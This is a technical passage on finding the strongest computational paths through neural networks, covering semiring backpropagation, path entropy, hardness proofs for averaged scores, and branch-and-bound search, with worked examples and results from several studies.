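The answer is 6, and following the pointers from *s* gives the path through *b* and *c*. The 6 and the −5 that misled the greedy search can't cancel here, because the program compares them instead of adding them. The program still uses each of the eight edges once.

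### Semirings

Addition and the maximum are interchangeable here because both belong to a structure that mathematicians call a semiring. It consists of a set of values and two operations, written ⊕ and ⊗, that meet four conditions:

- Values combined with ⊕ give the same result in any order and any grouping, and there is a neutral value 0̄ that changes nothing when combined with ⊕.
- Values combined with ⊗ give the same result in any grouping, and there is a neutral value 1̄ for ⊗.
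- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so *x* ⊗ (*y* ⊕ *z*) equals (*x* ⊗ *y*) ⊕ (*x* ⊗ *z*), and the same holds with *x* on the right.
- Combining any value with 0̄ by ⊗ gives 0̄.

These conditions don't require subtraction or division. Ordinary numbers with + and × meet them, with 0 and 1 as the neutral values, and so do the non-negative numbers with the maximum in place of +.

Semiring backpropagation, as Du and colleagues call their method, starts with 1̄ at the output and 0̄ everywhere else. It then goes through the nodes in reverse order and, for each edge from *u* to *v*, updates the value *B* stored at *u*:

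$$B[u]\ \leftarrow\ B[u]\ \oplus\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\otimes B[v]\right)$$

When it reaches the source, the stored value is

$$\bigoplus_{p\,\in\,P(s,t)}\ \bigotimes_{(u\to v)\,\in\,p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}$$

This is the chain-rule sum over paths when the operations are + and ×, and the value of the strongest path when they are the maximum and ×. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) explains the general principle that the program determines which combinations to consider and the semiring determines how to score and combine them. Changing the semiring changes what the program computes but not the order of its running time, as long as each operation still takes constant time. For example, using the minimum for ⊕ and addition for ⊗ gives the cheapest route through a graph whose labels are costs.

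The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025) traces it to Schützenberger's work on automata in 1961, from which it spread to parsing, databases and logic programming. The max-product recursion goes back to a 1967 paper by Andrew Viterbi on decoding signals. Du and colleagues' contribution was to run such recursions on the gradient graph.

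### Negative derivatives

Local derivatives can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two values. For example, the maximum of 2 and 3 is 3, which becomes −3 when multiplied by −1, but multiplying first gives −2 and −3, whose maximum is −2. The distributive law therefore fails, so the real numbers with maximum and multiplication are not a semiring, although Du and colleagues define their max-product semiring over all real numbers. Xiong and colleagues use the same recursion on graph neural networks and state that it requires non-negative factors.

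The small network already had a negative edge, from *b* to *d*, but it caused no error because only one route leads on from *d*. A negative edge causes an error only if the program has already discarded a route that would have ranked first after the change of sign. This happens if we change the label on the edge from *s* to *b* from 1 to −1. The four paths then have values 4, 2, −6 and 5. At *b* the program keeps the 6 and discards the −5, as before. At *s* it multiplies the 6 by −1, compares the resulting −6 with the 4 from *a*, and returns 4. It misses both the highest value, 5, and the largest in absolute value, −6.

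One way to handle negative edges is to keep both the largest and the smallest path product at each node. Multiplying by a negative weight reverses their order, so the smallest product beyond the edge gives the largest product among paths that start with that edge, and vice versa.

| Node | Largest product | Smallest product |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 2 | 2 |
| *d* | 1 | 1 |
| *a* | 2, through *c* | 1, through *d* |
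| *b* | 6, through *c* | −5, through *d* |
| *s* | −1 × (−5) = 5, through *b* and *d* | −1 × 6 = −6, through *b* and *c* |

A single sweep now correctly finds both the path that raises the output most and the path that lowers it most, with about twice the arithmetic. The strongest path in absolute value is always one of these two, so the sweep finds it too.

The other repair is to remove the minus signs and rank paths by absolute value. The labels are then non-negative, so the plain recursion works. In the changed network it returns 6 for the path through *b* and *c*. Multiplying the original labels along that path gives its actual value, −6. The strongest positive path ranks second, so this sweep doesn't find it.

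Du and colleagues mention absolute values as an option, but according to their appendix, their code uses the first repair. Each node has four extra fields, which hold the most positive gradient, the most negative gradient and a pointer for each. The faulty definition therefore doesn't affect their results.

Using absolute values lets Liu and colleagues turn the search for the strongest path into a search for the longest path. They replace each label with the logarithm of its absolute value. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the strongest path is the longest one when length is the sum of the new labels. Finding the longest path is easy in computation graphs because they have no loops, which would make the problem hard. Liu and colleagues point out that one can even find the *k* longest paths in time polynomial in both *k* and the size of the network, as long as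 there is only one input and no averaging.

### The *k* strongest paths

One path is often not enough to explain a behaviour, and when the search uses absolute values, the top path may have the wrong sign for the analyst's question. Xiong and colleagues therefore extended the max-product search to return as many paths as the analyst wants, adapting a method that Dennis Nilsson published in 1998 for probabilistic expert systems.

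After finding the strongest path, they sort all the others into groups according to where they first leave it. The next strongest path must be the best path in one of these groups. In the changed network, the absolute values stored by the sweep are 2 at *a*, 6 at *b*, 2 at *c* and 1 at *d*, and the search continues as follows:

1. The strongest path goes through *b* and *c*, with an absolute value of 6.
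2. Paths that leave it at *s* must go through *a*. The best of them has the value 2 × 2 = 4, using the value stored at *a*.
3. The only path that leaves it at *b* goes through *d*, with a value of 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. This beats 4, so it is the second strongest path.
4. That group is now empty. The best path through *a*, with a value of 4, comes third.
5. The only path left goes through *a* and *d*, with a value of 2.

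Restoring the signs gives −6, 5, 4 and 2. The program didn't need a new sweep for any of these steps, because the values stored in the first sweep already gave the best way to continue from each node. The analyst also doesn't need to choose *k* in advance and can stop at any point.

For graph neural networks, Xiong and colleagues prove that the running time is at most proportional to

$$LM^2\bar N^2+\tilde K L^2M\bar N$$

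Here *L* is the number of layers, *M* the number of nodes in the input graph, *N̄* the largest number of neurons in any node's vector, and *K̃* the number of walks the search returns. The left-hand term is the work of the sweep. Each layer has up to *MN̄* neurons, so up to (*MN̄*)² edges join it to the next, and there are *L* such steps. The right-hand term is the extra work of listing the walks, which grows in proportion to the number of walks.

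For the 25-node test graphs from the earlier timing example, the network has three layers and vectors of up to 20 numbers. The sweep term is therefore 3 × 25² × 20² = 750,000, and each walk adds 9 × 25 × 20 = 4,500, so the total for 100 walks is 1.2 million. Running a new sweep for every group would raise the total to more than 225 million, close to the 312.5 million neuron-level walks in the network. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these are not exact operation counts, but they show how much computation the program saves by reusing stored values.

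The search found the 100 strongest neuron-level walks in 3.4 seconds, while scoring every walk took more than three hours. Xiong and colleagues checked the ranking on one graph from each of two classes, and it matched the full list both times. Their edge labels are shares of the output instead of derivatives, but the search only requires that a path's score be the product of its edge labels. They note that the search applies to any feed-forward network.

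The two lists also show some limits of ranking individual paths. In the first graph, all 100 walks pass through the same two hidden neurons, number 9 after the first layer and number 11 after the second. They differ only in which nodes of the input graph they visit, and the strongest 54 have the same score to six decimal places. An analyst looking at these walks would learn about only one combination of neurons.

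In the second graph, the 64 strongest walks are all negative, so a search by absolute value has to return 65 walks to find the strongest positive one. The formula therefore uses *K̃*, the number of walks returned, instead of the number of positive walks the analyst wants. Xiong and colleagues expect *K̃* to be less than twice that number because, in ten molecules at their recommended settings for the scores, more than half of the strongest walks were positive. The second graph is an exception. A search that kept both the largest and smallest product at each node would have found its strongest positive walk in the first sweep.

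Memory can limit the exact search more than time does. The search stores every edge label, and Xiong and colleagues estimate that one layer of the network for the 1,000-person epidemic would need 1,000² × 32², or about a billion, numbers. Most of these would be zeros for pairs of people who had no contact. There are only about 4,000 links between people, plus one from each person to themselves, so storing just these edges would take about 5 million numbers.

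### Keys, queries and values

Du and colleagues tested the max-product search on transformers by looking at the point where a token's vector enters an attention layer. From there, the signal can continue through the skip connection, through the token's query or key, which help set the amount of attention, or through its value, which carries the content. For each of the four branches, they recorded the gradient along the strongest path.

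They began with a task whose result they could predict. The input was a list of ten numbers, each with 20 possible values, and the model had to decide whether the first number appeared again. In a shortened example, the answer is yes for 1, 4, 6, 1 and no for 3, 4, 6, 2. They generated 10,000 lists and trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and vectors of 16 numbers until it made no errors on the validation data.

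A natural way to solve this task is to compare the first number with all the others. In a transformer, this means matching the first token's query against the other tokens' keys. Du and colleagues therefore expected the strongest paths to go through the query for the first token and through the keys for the others, especially for the repeated number. The results matched these predictions, and the highest gradient went through the repeated number's key. This is good evidence that the search can pick out a sensible mechanism. But they inferred the mechanism from the task and did not confirm it by changing the trained model's keys or queries, so the results agree with an expectation rather than a known answer.

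The larger experiment tested subject-verb agreement in the six-layer BERT. Du and colleagues drew 1,000 sentences with at least one attractor from the data of Linzen and colleagues, and kept the 670 in which the subject and every attractor are each a single token in BERT. In one sentence the subject is "albums", the attractor is "band", and the candidates for the masked verb are "have" and "has". The quantity of interest was the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs, which equals the difference between their scores, the quantity used in the earlier studies.

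Each of the 512 numbers in a word's vector is a separate starting node in this model, and Du and colleagues took the strongest path from any of them. The subject's strongest path went mostly through the skip connections in the first five layers and entirely through the attention mechanism in the last layer, where 76% of the max-product gradient went through the subject's key. Attractors showed a similar pattern, but their strongest paths had smaller values than the subject's. Averaged over all tokens, the strongest paths mostly used the skip connection in every layer, and the rest divided more evenly between keys and values.

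Part of this result follows from BERT's design. The model predicts the verb from the final vector at the masked position, so information still at the subject when the last layer begins can reach the prediction only through attention. It must pass through the subject's key or value, because the subject's query in that layer affects only the subject's own final vector, which the prediction does not use. The 76% is therefore a share between only two branches, where an even split would be 50%.

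The preference for keys is still informative, because the value carries content and so might be expected to carry the subject's number. Du and colleagues speculate that BERT gets agreement right mainly by giving the subject and the attractors the right amounts of attention. However, the 76% describes only the strongest paths, not the whole gradient. The value branch could have the larger total if it contained many more paths of moderate strength.

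The greedy search found mostly skip connections in BERT, possibly because positive and negative paths through attention heads cancel. Du and colleagues avoided cancellation and still found skip connections in the early layers, so cancellation alone cannot explain the earlier result. But searching for the strongest neuron-level path introduces a different bias towards skip connections. Suppose a skip connection passes on a derivative of 1 along a single edge, while an attention block divides the same total among 100 paths worth 0.01 each. The two contribute equally to the gradient, but the path through the skip connection is 100 times as strong as any path through the block.

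### Linear time in practice

Max-product search needs the label of every edge, which standard deep learning software doesn't provide. Du and colleagues therefore wrote their own automatic differentiation library, based on a teaching tool called Brunoflow. They designed the code to be easy to read and extend rather than fast.

Running three semirings together on one sentence could take several minutes with the six-layer BERT. This must have been unusual, because all the experiments took about 10 CPU-hours, which averages less than a minute for each of the 670 agreement sentences even if they used all of that time. The greedy search took about half a minute per sentence on a GPU. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the hardware differed and the greedy search used a much coarser graph, but they show that an algorithm with linear running time can still be slow in practice. Du and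 colleagues recommend building semirings into the major deep learning frameworks, which already have fast code for ordinary backpropagation.

### When the strongest path carries little

The strongest path may account for only a small part of a network's behaviour. In the LSTM, Lu and colleagues found that the top gate-level path carried between 3% and 47% of the positive influence, depending on the sentence. There are far more neuron-level paths, so the strongest of them will often carry a much smaller share.

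The strongest path also depends on how the network divides its computation among neurons. Take the original small network, whose paths have values 4, 2, 6 and −5, and replace *c* with two identical neurons that each have half of its effect on the output. The network computes the same function, and the derivative is still 7. But every path through *c* has become two paths with half the value, so the 6 is now two 3s. The strongest path in absolute value is now the one through *b* and *d*, with value −5, so an exact search would return a path with the opposite sign.

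An analyst therefore needs to know how widely the influence is spread before relying on the strongest path. Du and colleagues measure this with path entropy. They take the absolute value of each path's gradient, *g*(*p*), and divide it by the total of all the absolute values, *Z*. The shares add up to 1 like probabilities, and the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_p\frac{|g(p)|}{Z}\log\frac{|g(p)|}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_p|g(p)|$$

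The entropy is zero if a single path has all the gradient, and highest if all paths have equal shares. In the original small network the absolute values are 4, 2, 6 and 5, so *Z* is 17 and the entropy is 1.32 with natural logarithms. Raising *e* to that power makes the entropy easier to interpret. The result, 3.7, means that the gradient is spread as widely as it would be over 3.7 equally strong paths. If the four values were 97, 1, 1 and 1, the result would be 1.2.

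### Computing entropy without listing the paths

The formula for entropy has one term for every path, but a suitable semiring gives the result in a single sweep. Du and colleagues use the expectation semiring, which Jason Eisner introduced in 2002. Its values are pairs of numbers, with the operations

$$(x_1,y_1)\oplus(x_2,y_2)=(x_1+x_2,\ y_1+y_2)\qquad\quad(x_1,y_1)\otimes(x_2,y_2)=(x_1x_2,\ x_1y_2+x_2y_1)$$

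Each edge with the label *w* gets the pair (|*w*|, |*w*| log |*w*|). The first number is computed as in ordinary backpropagation, but with the minus signs removed. Multiplying the pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) gives *x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁ as the second number. If *y*₁ = *x*₁ log *x*₁ and *y*₂ = *x*₂ log *x*₂, this equals *x*₁*x*₂ log(*x*₁*x*₂), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Multiplying the pairs along a path therefore gives the path's absolute value and that value times its logarithm.

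In the small network, the sweep stores these pairs:

| Node | Sum of absolute values | Sum of each value times its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| *t* | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 2 | 1.39 |
| *d* | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | 3 | 1.39 |
| *b* | 11 | 18.80 |
| *s* | 17 | 25.73 |

The entropy follows from the two numbers at *s*:

$$H=\log Z-\frac1Z\sum_p|g(p)|\log|g(p)|=\log 17-\frac{25.73}{17}\approx1.32$$

This matches the direct calculation. The first number at *b* also shows, on its own, that the paths from *b* have a total strength of 11, compared with 3 for those from *a* onwards, even though the ordinary gradient of 1 made *b* look minor.

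### Entropy and difficulty

Du and colleagues first checked that entropy behaves sensibly. In BERT, it rose with sentence length, as expected, because longer sentences create more paths. They also trained simple networks of different widths on data with four random features, only one of which determined the answer. Entropy rose with network width and was consistently higher for the relevant feature than for the others.

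These checks also show that raw entropies are hard to compare across networks or sentences of different sizes. For example, splitting *c* into two identical neurons doesn't change what the small network computes, but it raises the entropy from 1.32 to 1.73, equivalent to going from 3.7 to 5.6 equally strong paths.

Du and colleagues' main prediction was that harder tasks would lead to higher entropy, because the model would need more of its paths. To test this, they trained the same two-layer transformer architecture on many artificial tasks, using three random starting points for each. Every input was a list of 36 numbers. In some tasks, the model had to determine whether the list contained certain numbers or whether two neighbouring numbers were equal. In others, it had to count the ones and put the count into one of several ranges. They left out any model with a validation accuracy of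 90% or less, so that failures to learn would not distort the comparison.

They measured difficulty by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the inputs and the model. To calculate it, they trained the model on larger and larger portions of the data and added up its losses. The more examples the model needs to learn a task, the higher the task's score.

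The prediction failed. On the tasks with two possible answers, entropy fell as difficulty rose. On the counting tasks, it first fell and then rose. Du and colleagues speculate that the model can solve very easy tasks without concentrating on particular paths, that moderately difficult tasks force it to concentrate, and that the hardest ones require more of the network again. This explanation would fit both patterns, but they came up with it after seeing the data and did not test it on new tasks.

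A second test within BERT found no relationship either. Du and colleagues took 1,000 agreement sentences with one to four attractors, compared only those of similar length, and found almost no correlation between the number of attractors and entropy. They caution that more attractors do not necessarily make a sentence harder for BERT, so this result is weaker evidence against the prediction than the results from the artificial tasks.

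## Searching when a path's score is itself a sum

Max-product search is fast and exact when each path's score is a single product, but many scores analysts want are sums of products. A path's contribution, for example, adds up products from dozens of points on the line between the baseline and the input, and averaging over a dataset adds more products. The score of a path through whole token vectors or attention heads is also a sum, because it combines all the neuron-level paths inside it. In both cases, the search can no longer determine which partial paths are safe to discard.

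### Why one stored continuation is not enough

Suppose an analyst averages over two inputs with equal weight. The source *s* reaches a node *m* through either *a* or *b*, and *m* reaches the output *t* through either *c* or *d*. The gradients along each half of the route differ between the two inputs:

| Part of the path | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *s* to *m* through *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *s* to *m* through *b* | 0 | 2 |
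| *m* to *t* through *c* | 4 | 0 |
| *m* to *t* through *d* | 0 | 3 |

To score a whole path, we multiply its two halves on each input and then average the results:

| | Continues through *c* | Continues through *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Starts through *a* | (4 + 0)/2 = 2 | (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 |
| Starts through *b* | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 | (0 + 6)/2 = 3 |

A path that starts through *a* scores highest if it continues through *c*, and a path that starts through *b* scores highest if it continues through *d*. Max-product search has to choose between *c* and *d* when it reaches *m*, before it has looked at the earlier part of the path. This is safe on a single input, but with two inputs the earlier part can have a different product on each, which can change which option is better. A program that stored the continuation with the higher average would keep *c*, which averages 2, over *d*, which averages 1.5.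 It would then return the path through *a* and *c*, which scores 2, and miss the path through *b* and *d*, which scores 3.

Searching each input separately can also miss the path with the highest average. Suppose three paths have the values (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3) on two inputs. The third has the highest average, but it is not the strongest on either input.

Backpropagation moves sums past products, and max-product search moves maxima past products. Soop and Lember (2025), in *Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models*, point out that the two techniques cannot be combined, because moving a maximum inside a sum can increase the result. If *P*ᵢ is the product along the start of a path on input *i*, and *Q*ᵢ(*q*) is the product along a continuation *q*, then

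$$\max_q\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|P_i\,Q_i(q)|\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_q\,|P_i\,Q_i(q)|$$

The left side must use the same continuation for all *n* inputs, while the right side can use a different one for each input. For the start through *a*, the left side is 2 and the right side is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, a score that no actual path has.

The program could store more than one continuation and discard one only if another is at least as strong on every input. In the example, it would have to keep both *c* and *d*. In a deep network, the number of continuations to keep can double with every layer, which brings back the exponential growth.

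The same numbers also describe a node that groups two neurons. The columns then stand for the neurons instead of the inputs, and the scores are sums instead of averages, so the four paths score 4, 3, 0 and 6. Averaging is a special case of grouping, with one copy of the network for each input and all the copies of a neuron treated as one node. The copies of the network never feed each other, whereas the neurons in an ordinary group usually feed every neuron in the next group.

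### Proofs that the problem is hard

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* remarks that averaging rules out dynamic programming but gives no proof. *Reachability Under Uncertainty* (Chang and Amir, 2012) had already proved this for a problem with the same mathematical form, finding the most reliable route through a network whose links sometimes fail. The chance of failure depends on a hidden condition, such as a software fault that affects several links at once. Under each condition, the chance that a route works is the product of the chances that its links work, and the route's overall reliability is the average of these products over the conditions. The conditions correspond to inputs, and the links' chances of working correspond to edge labels.

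Chang and Amir proved that deciding whether any route reaches a given reliability is NP-complete. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a search for the best route:

1. The puzzle consists of clauses with three terms each, such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". The task is to make every variable true or false so that each clause has at least one true term.
2. The network is a chain in which two edges join each node to the next. In the first part of the chain, a path makes each variable true or false by choosing one edge of a pair. In the second part, it selects one term from each clause.
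3. There is one input for every term. On that input, an edge has the label 0 if it makes the term false or rules out selecting it, and 1 otherwise.
4. A path's product is therefore 1 on the inputs for terms that are both true and selected, and 0 on the rest. At most one of a clause's three terms can qualify, so no path averages more than 1/3. A path reaches 1/3 only if it solves the puzzle.

A fast method for finding the best path would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. All the labels in this construction are 0 or 1, so no terms cancel and the difficulty comes from the averaging alone.

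*Parsing Inside-Out* contains a similar proof that covers grouped neurons. The proof is about hidden Markov models, which produce a string of symbols while moving through hidden states. A string's probability is a sum over every sequence of states that could have produced it, just as a coarse path's score is a sum over the neuron-level paths inside it. Finding the most likely string is also NP-complete. Soop and Lember cite a stronger result that no fast method can guarantee a string whose probability is within any fixed factor of the highest, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution.

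These proofs cover the worst case, and a trained network may not resemble a logic puzzle. The number of inputs in Chang and Amir's construction also grows with the size of the puzzle. Chang and Amir give an approximate method for a small number of conditions. It rounds the values and stores, at each node, one path for every combination of values across the conditions. If each input allowed only ten values, two inputs would need 100 entries per node, but using 50 points on the line from a baseline as inputs would need 10⁵⁰.

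Chang and Amir also consider a substitute that takes less computation, which averages the logarithms of a path's values instead of the values themselves. Logarithms add up along a path, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the best path by this measure. That path's true reliability is a lower bound on the highest reliability of any path. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a path that is blocked on even one input ranks last. All four paths in the example above have a zero on at least one input, so they all get the same score. Such ties would be common in networks whose neurons are often silent.

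### Approximate search for grouped neurons

Xiong and colleagues met the grouped version of the problem in graph neural networks. Their exact search finds the strongest walks through single neurons, but analysts usually want walks through whole nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. For these, Xiong and colleagues use an approximate search that works backwards from the output. At each node it does the following:

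1. For every possible next node, it calculates a list with one number for each neuron in the current node. The number measures how much of the output that neuron would account for if the walk continued that way.
2. It adds up each list and chooses the next node with the largest total.
3. It stores this choice along with the whole list.

Because the search keeps the list, it scores its chosen continuations exactly. Errors can arise only when it chooses the next node, and they don't build up from layer to layer as long as the choices are right.

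If the columns in the example are read as neurons, the lists at *m* are (4, 0) for *c* and (0, 3) for *d*. Their totals are 4 and 3, so the search stores *c*. With *c* stored, starting from *s* through *a* gives 4 and starting through *b* gives 0, so the search returns a walk with a score of 4, although the best walk scores 6.

Adding up the list gives every neuron in the node the same importance. This is correct if the earlier part of the walk feeds all of them equally, as the start through *a* does with (1, 1), but the start through *b*, with (0, 2), feeds only one. The labels between two nodes form a matrix with one column for each receiving neuron. Xiong and colleagues' condition, which they call the column-similarity assumption, is that these columns are nearly the same.

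To check this assumption, they measured the cosine similarity between each column and the average column, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With their recommended settings, the mean was above 0.8 on all four datasets. But cosine similarity ignores the size of the columns, so this check is weaker than the assumption. Suppose every start fed *c* and *d* in the proportion 1 to 3. The columns would all have a similarity of 1, but the search would still choose the walk through *c*, worth 1 × 4 = 4, over the one through *d*, worth 3 × 3 = 9.

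Xiong and colleagues also compared the search's results with the true ranking, which they obtained by listing every walk for ten samples from each dataset. Accuracy depended on *γ*, a parameter that gives extra weight to positive connections when their rule divides the output among the neurons. The search was generally accurate when *γ* was at least 0.2, but had low accuracy when *γ* was 0.

Xiong and colleagues consider this failure unimportant because analysts rarely use a *γ* of 0 on graph networks, where it gives poor explanations. The failure matters more for influence paths. When *γ* is 0, each label is the amount that one neuron adds to the next neuron's total, divided by that total. If the neurons either fire or output zero, and have no bias terms, the total equals the next neuron's output. That output is also a factor in the following label, so it cancels when the labels are multiplied,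 leaving the input times the local derivatives along the path. The search therefore does badly at the setting closest to path influence, and its good results at higher settings may not carry over.

The largest test used the simulated epidemic with 1,000 people. The network predicted who would be infected after four steps with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for a predictor with full knowledge of how the simulation worked. The simulation recorded the chain of people through whom each infection travelled, so Xiong and colleagues could check whether the search recovered it. The true chain was among the top five walks in 94.22% of cases. Two simpler methods, which built walks out of the edges with the highest integrated gradients, did clearly worse.

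This figure measures the network, the scoring rule and the search together. A high result requires all three to work reasonably well, but it does not establish that the five walks had the highest scores. Checking that would require listing all the walks. The task may also be easier than the size of the graph suggests, since only three chains were possible in the one case that Xiong and colleagues illustrate.

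The search is very fast when the analyst wants only a few walks:

| Walks returned | 25-node graphs | 1,000-person epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 0.137 seconds |
| 25 | 0.123 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.6 seconds | 86 seconds |
| All, by listing | 15.9 seconds | Over 10¹¹ seconds (estimate) |

It also needs less memory than the exact search, because it can work from the activations and weights without storing every label. For one layer of the epidemic network, this reduces the storage from about a billion numbers to about a million.

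An analyst can partly guard against wrong choices by asking for extra walks and sorting them afterwards. In the example, the search would return the walk worth 6 last, so the analyst would have to ask for all four walks to get it. Xiong and colleagues also suggest dividing each node's neurons into clusters with similar columns. This would make the assumption more accurate, but the running time would again grow exponentially with depth. They have no theoretical guarantee of the method's accuracy.

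### Best-first search for averaged inputs

Liu and colleagues developed an exact search for scores averaged over inputs. It uses the inequality that prevents dynamic programming. Moving the maximum inside the sum gives an upper bound on the best score in a group of paths. If that bound is below the score of a path already found, the search can skip the group.

The program first runs one max-product sweep for each input, using absolute values. This gives every node *u* a number *R*ᵤ(*i*), which is the strength of the best continuation from *u* to the output on input *i*:

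$$R_u(i)=\max_{u\to v}\ \left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}(i)\right|\,R_v(i),\qquad R_t(i)=1$$

The search then builds paths from the source. A prefix is the beginning of a path, and it stands for all the paths that start that way. If a prefix ends at *u* and its product on input *i* is *P*ᵢ, the average contribution of any path that completes it has an absolute value of at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|P_i|\,R_u(i)$$

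For integrated gradients, the points on the line count as the inputs, and *P*ᵢ also includes the starting input's distance from its baseline value. If the analyst also averages over several images, the program treats all the points for all the images as one list of inputs.

At node *m* in the example, *R* is 4 on the first input and 3 on the second. The start through *a* therefore has the bound (1 × 4 + 1 × 3)/2 = 3.5, and the start through *b* has (0 × 4 + 2 × 3)/2 = 3. Keeping a separate *R* for each input matters because if the program used the larger value, 4, for both inputs, the two starts would get the same bound, 4.

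The program keeps its prefixes in a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the entry with the highest number. When it takes out a prefix, it replaces it with all the versions that are one step longer. Complete paths go into the same queue with their exact scores. Leaving out the steps into *m*, which do not change the bounds, the search runs as follows:

| Entry taken out | What the program does | Queue afterwards |
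|---|---|---|
| Start through *a*, bound 3.5 | Adds two complete paths, worth 2 and 1.5 | *b*: 3; *a*, *c*: 2; *a*, *d*: 1.5 |
| Start through *b*, bound 3 | Adds two complete paths, worth 0 and 3 | *b*, *d*: 3; *a*, *c*: 2; *a*, *d*: 1.5; *b*, *c*: 0 |
| Path through *b* and *d*, worth 3 | Returns it as the strongest path | *a*, *c*: 2; *a*, *d*: 1.5; *b*, *c*: 0 |

The search opened the prefix through *a* first because its bound was higher, but the exact scores corrected that order. The network is so small that the search scored every path and saved no work. It saves work only when it can leave some prefixes unopened. If there were a third way to reach *m*, with a product of 0.5 on both inputs, its bound would be 1.75. The search would then return the right answer without looking at any path that started that way, even if there were millions of them.

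The proof that the first complete path taken from the queue is the strongest has three steps:

1. Each path that the program has not yet returned belongs to exactly one entry in the queue, because opening a prefix divides its paths among the longer versions without losing or repeating any.
2. Extending a prefix never raises its bound. *R* at a node already assumes the best next step on each input, so any particular step can only match it or fall short. In the same way, the exact score of a complete path is never above the bound of the prefix it came from.
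3. When a complete path is at the front of the queue, every other entry has an equal or lower number. The paths in those entries cannot score higher than that number, so none of them is stronger.

The same argument applies to each path returned after the first, so the analyst can stop at any time and be sure that the paths returned so far are the strongest, in the right order.

### How far the search scales

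Liu and colleagues timed the search for the 100,000 strongest paths in digit classifiers, using single neurons as nodes. Their standard test used a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, 32 points on the line and 16 images, so each score was an average of 512 products. They then increased one quantity at a time. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the width of the layers, faster than in proportion to the depth, and more slowly than in proportion to the number of points or images.

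The deepest network had 12 hidden layers and about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths. The search found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. Memory use peaked at 80 GB, but the laptop had 36 GB, so the operating system compressed data and moved some of it to disk, which may have slowed the search. The search time at first grows more slowly than the number of paths requested, then approaches direct proportion to it.

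The queue takes up much of this memory, because opening one prefix can add as many entries as the next layer has neurons. Liu and colleagues tried adding only the most promising extension and a single entry for all the others. In the standard test, this cut the largest queue from 3.7 million entries to about 200,000. Across their tests, it made the search 1.8 to 12 times slower.

The search may be slower on other networks, because its speed depends on how close the bounds are to the true scores. If the same continuation is strongest on every input, the bound is exact and the search goes almost straight to the best path. Neighbouring points on the line from a baseline probably often share the same strongest continuation, which may be why adding more points slowed the search so little. The bound will be much too high when different continuations are strongest on different inputs. It will also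 be too high for paths that are positive on some inputs and negative on others, because it adds up absolute values and ignores cancellation.

The networks in Chang and Amir's proof are an extreme case. Once a prefix has set all the variables, its bound is the fraction of terms that are true, since each true term still has a continuation that selects it. Swapping true and false for every variable also swaps them for every term, so at least one of the two settings makes half or more of the terms true and has a bound of at least 1/2. No path scores above 1/3, so the search must open every prefix with a bound of at least 1/2 before it returns a path. With 100 variables, there are at least 2⁹⁹ of these prefixes, or more than 10²⁹.

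Such searches, called branch and bound, have still been useful on other hard problems. Park and Darwiche (2012), in *Solving MAP Exactly using Systematic Search*, applied one to Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other. They looked for the most probable values of some quantities after summing over the rest, so their problem had the same mix of maxima and sums. Using a tighter upper bound than earlier methods, their search exactly solved many problems that were far too hard for methods based only on the network's structure.

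Soop and Lember found branch and bound clearly more efficient than listing every sequence in their Markov models, although none of the upper bounds they tried was consistently the best. They also calculated lower bounds by quickly finding a good sequence with an approximate method and scoring it exactly. The program can then discard any prefix whose upper bound is below that score. Always opening the most promising prefix required by far the fewest steps when there was no good lower bound, but working through the prefixes level by level was generally better when there was one.

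A similar rule could reduce the memory needed for influence paths. An analyst who wants 100,000 paths can discard any entry whose number is lower than the score of the 100,000th best complete path found so far, without changing the result. Running an approximate search first could supply good paths, so the program could start discarding entries sooner.

Liu and colleagues have not tested the search on very deep or very wide networks. They also warn that tight bounds are harder to find when nodes stand for groups of neurons, because each neuron in a group has its own bound and its own connections to the next group. They suggest tracking the lowest and highest possible value of each continuation instead of only its absolute size, which would account for some of the cancellation within a group. Without tighter bounds, an exact search through attention heads could be slower than one would expect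 from the small number of nodes.

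## Tracing paths in larger models

The exact search for averaged scores works on small digit classifiers, but in a language model it runs out of memory because it has to store a table of the derivatives of every number in one layer with respect to every number in the layer before. Liu and colleagues put the size of one table at 2.5 TB for GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model's weights take up only about 0.5 GB.

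The figure matches a text of the maximum length. GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 tokens and represents each with 768 numbers, so a layer holds 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers. At four bytes per derivative, the table for two layers takes

$$786{,}432^2\times 4\ \text{bytes}\approx 2.5\times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

A table's size grows with the square of the text's length, so ten tokens need only 236 MB. But the search needs a table for each of the 12 layers at every point on the line from the baseline, so 32 points take about 90 GB. A program could calculate each derivative when the search needs it instead of storing them all, but this would take longer.

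Researchers who study larger models have therefore changed the nodes, the score or the question:

| Approach | What a node is | Score | Does it identify single paths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-level analysis | An attention head or skip connection | Path contribution, summed over groups of paths | No, only groups |
| Neuron paths | A neuron in a feed-forward block | Joint effect of one neuron per layer | One list of neurons, without the links between them |
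| Attribution graphs | A learned feature at one token | Share of influence, summed over all paths | No, only nodes and edges |
| RIFT | A token's vector after one layer | Resistance of a route, from attention weights | Yes, one per input token |

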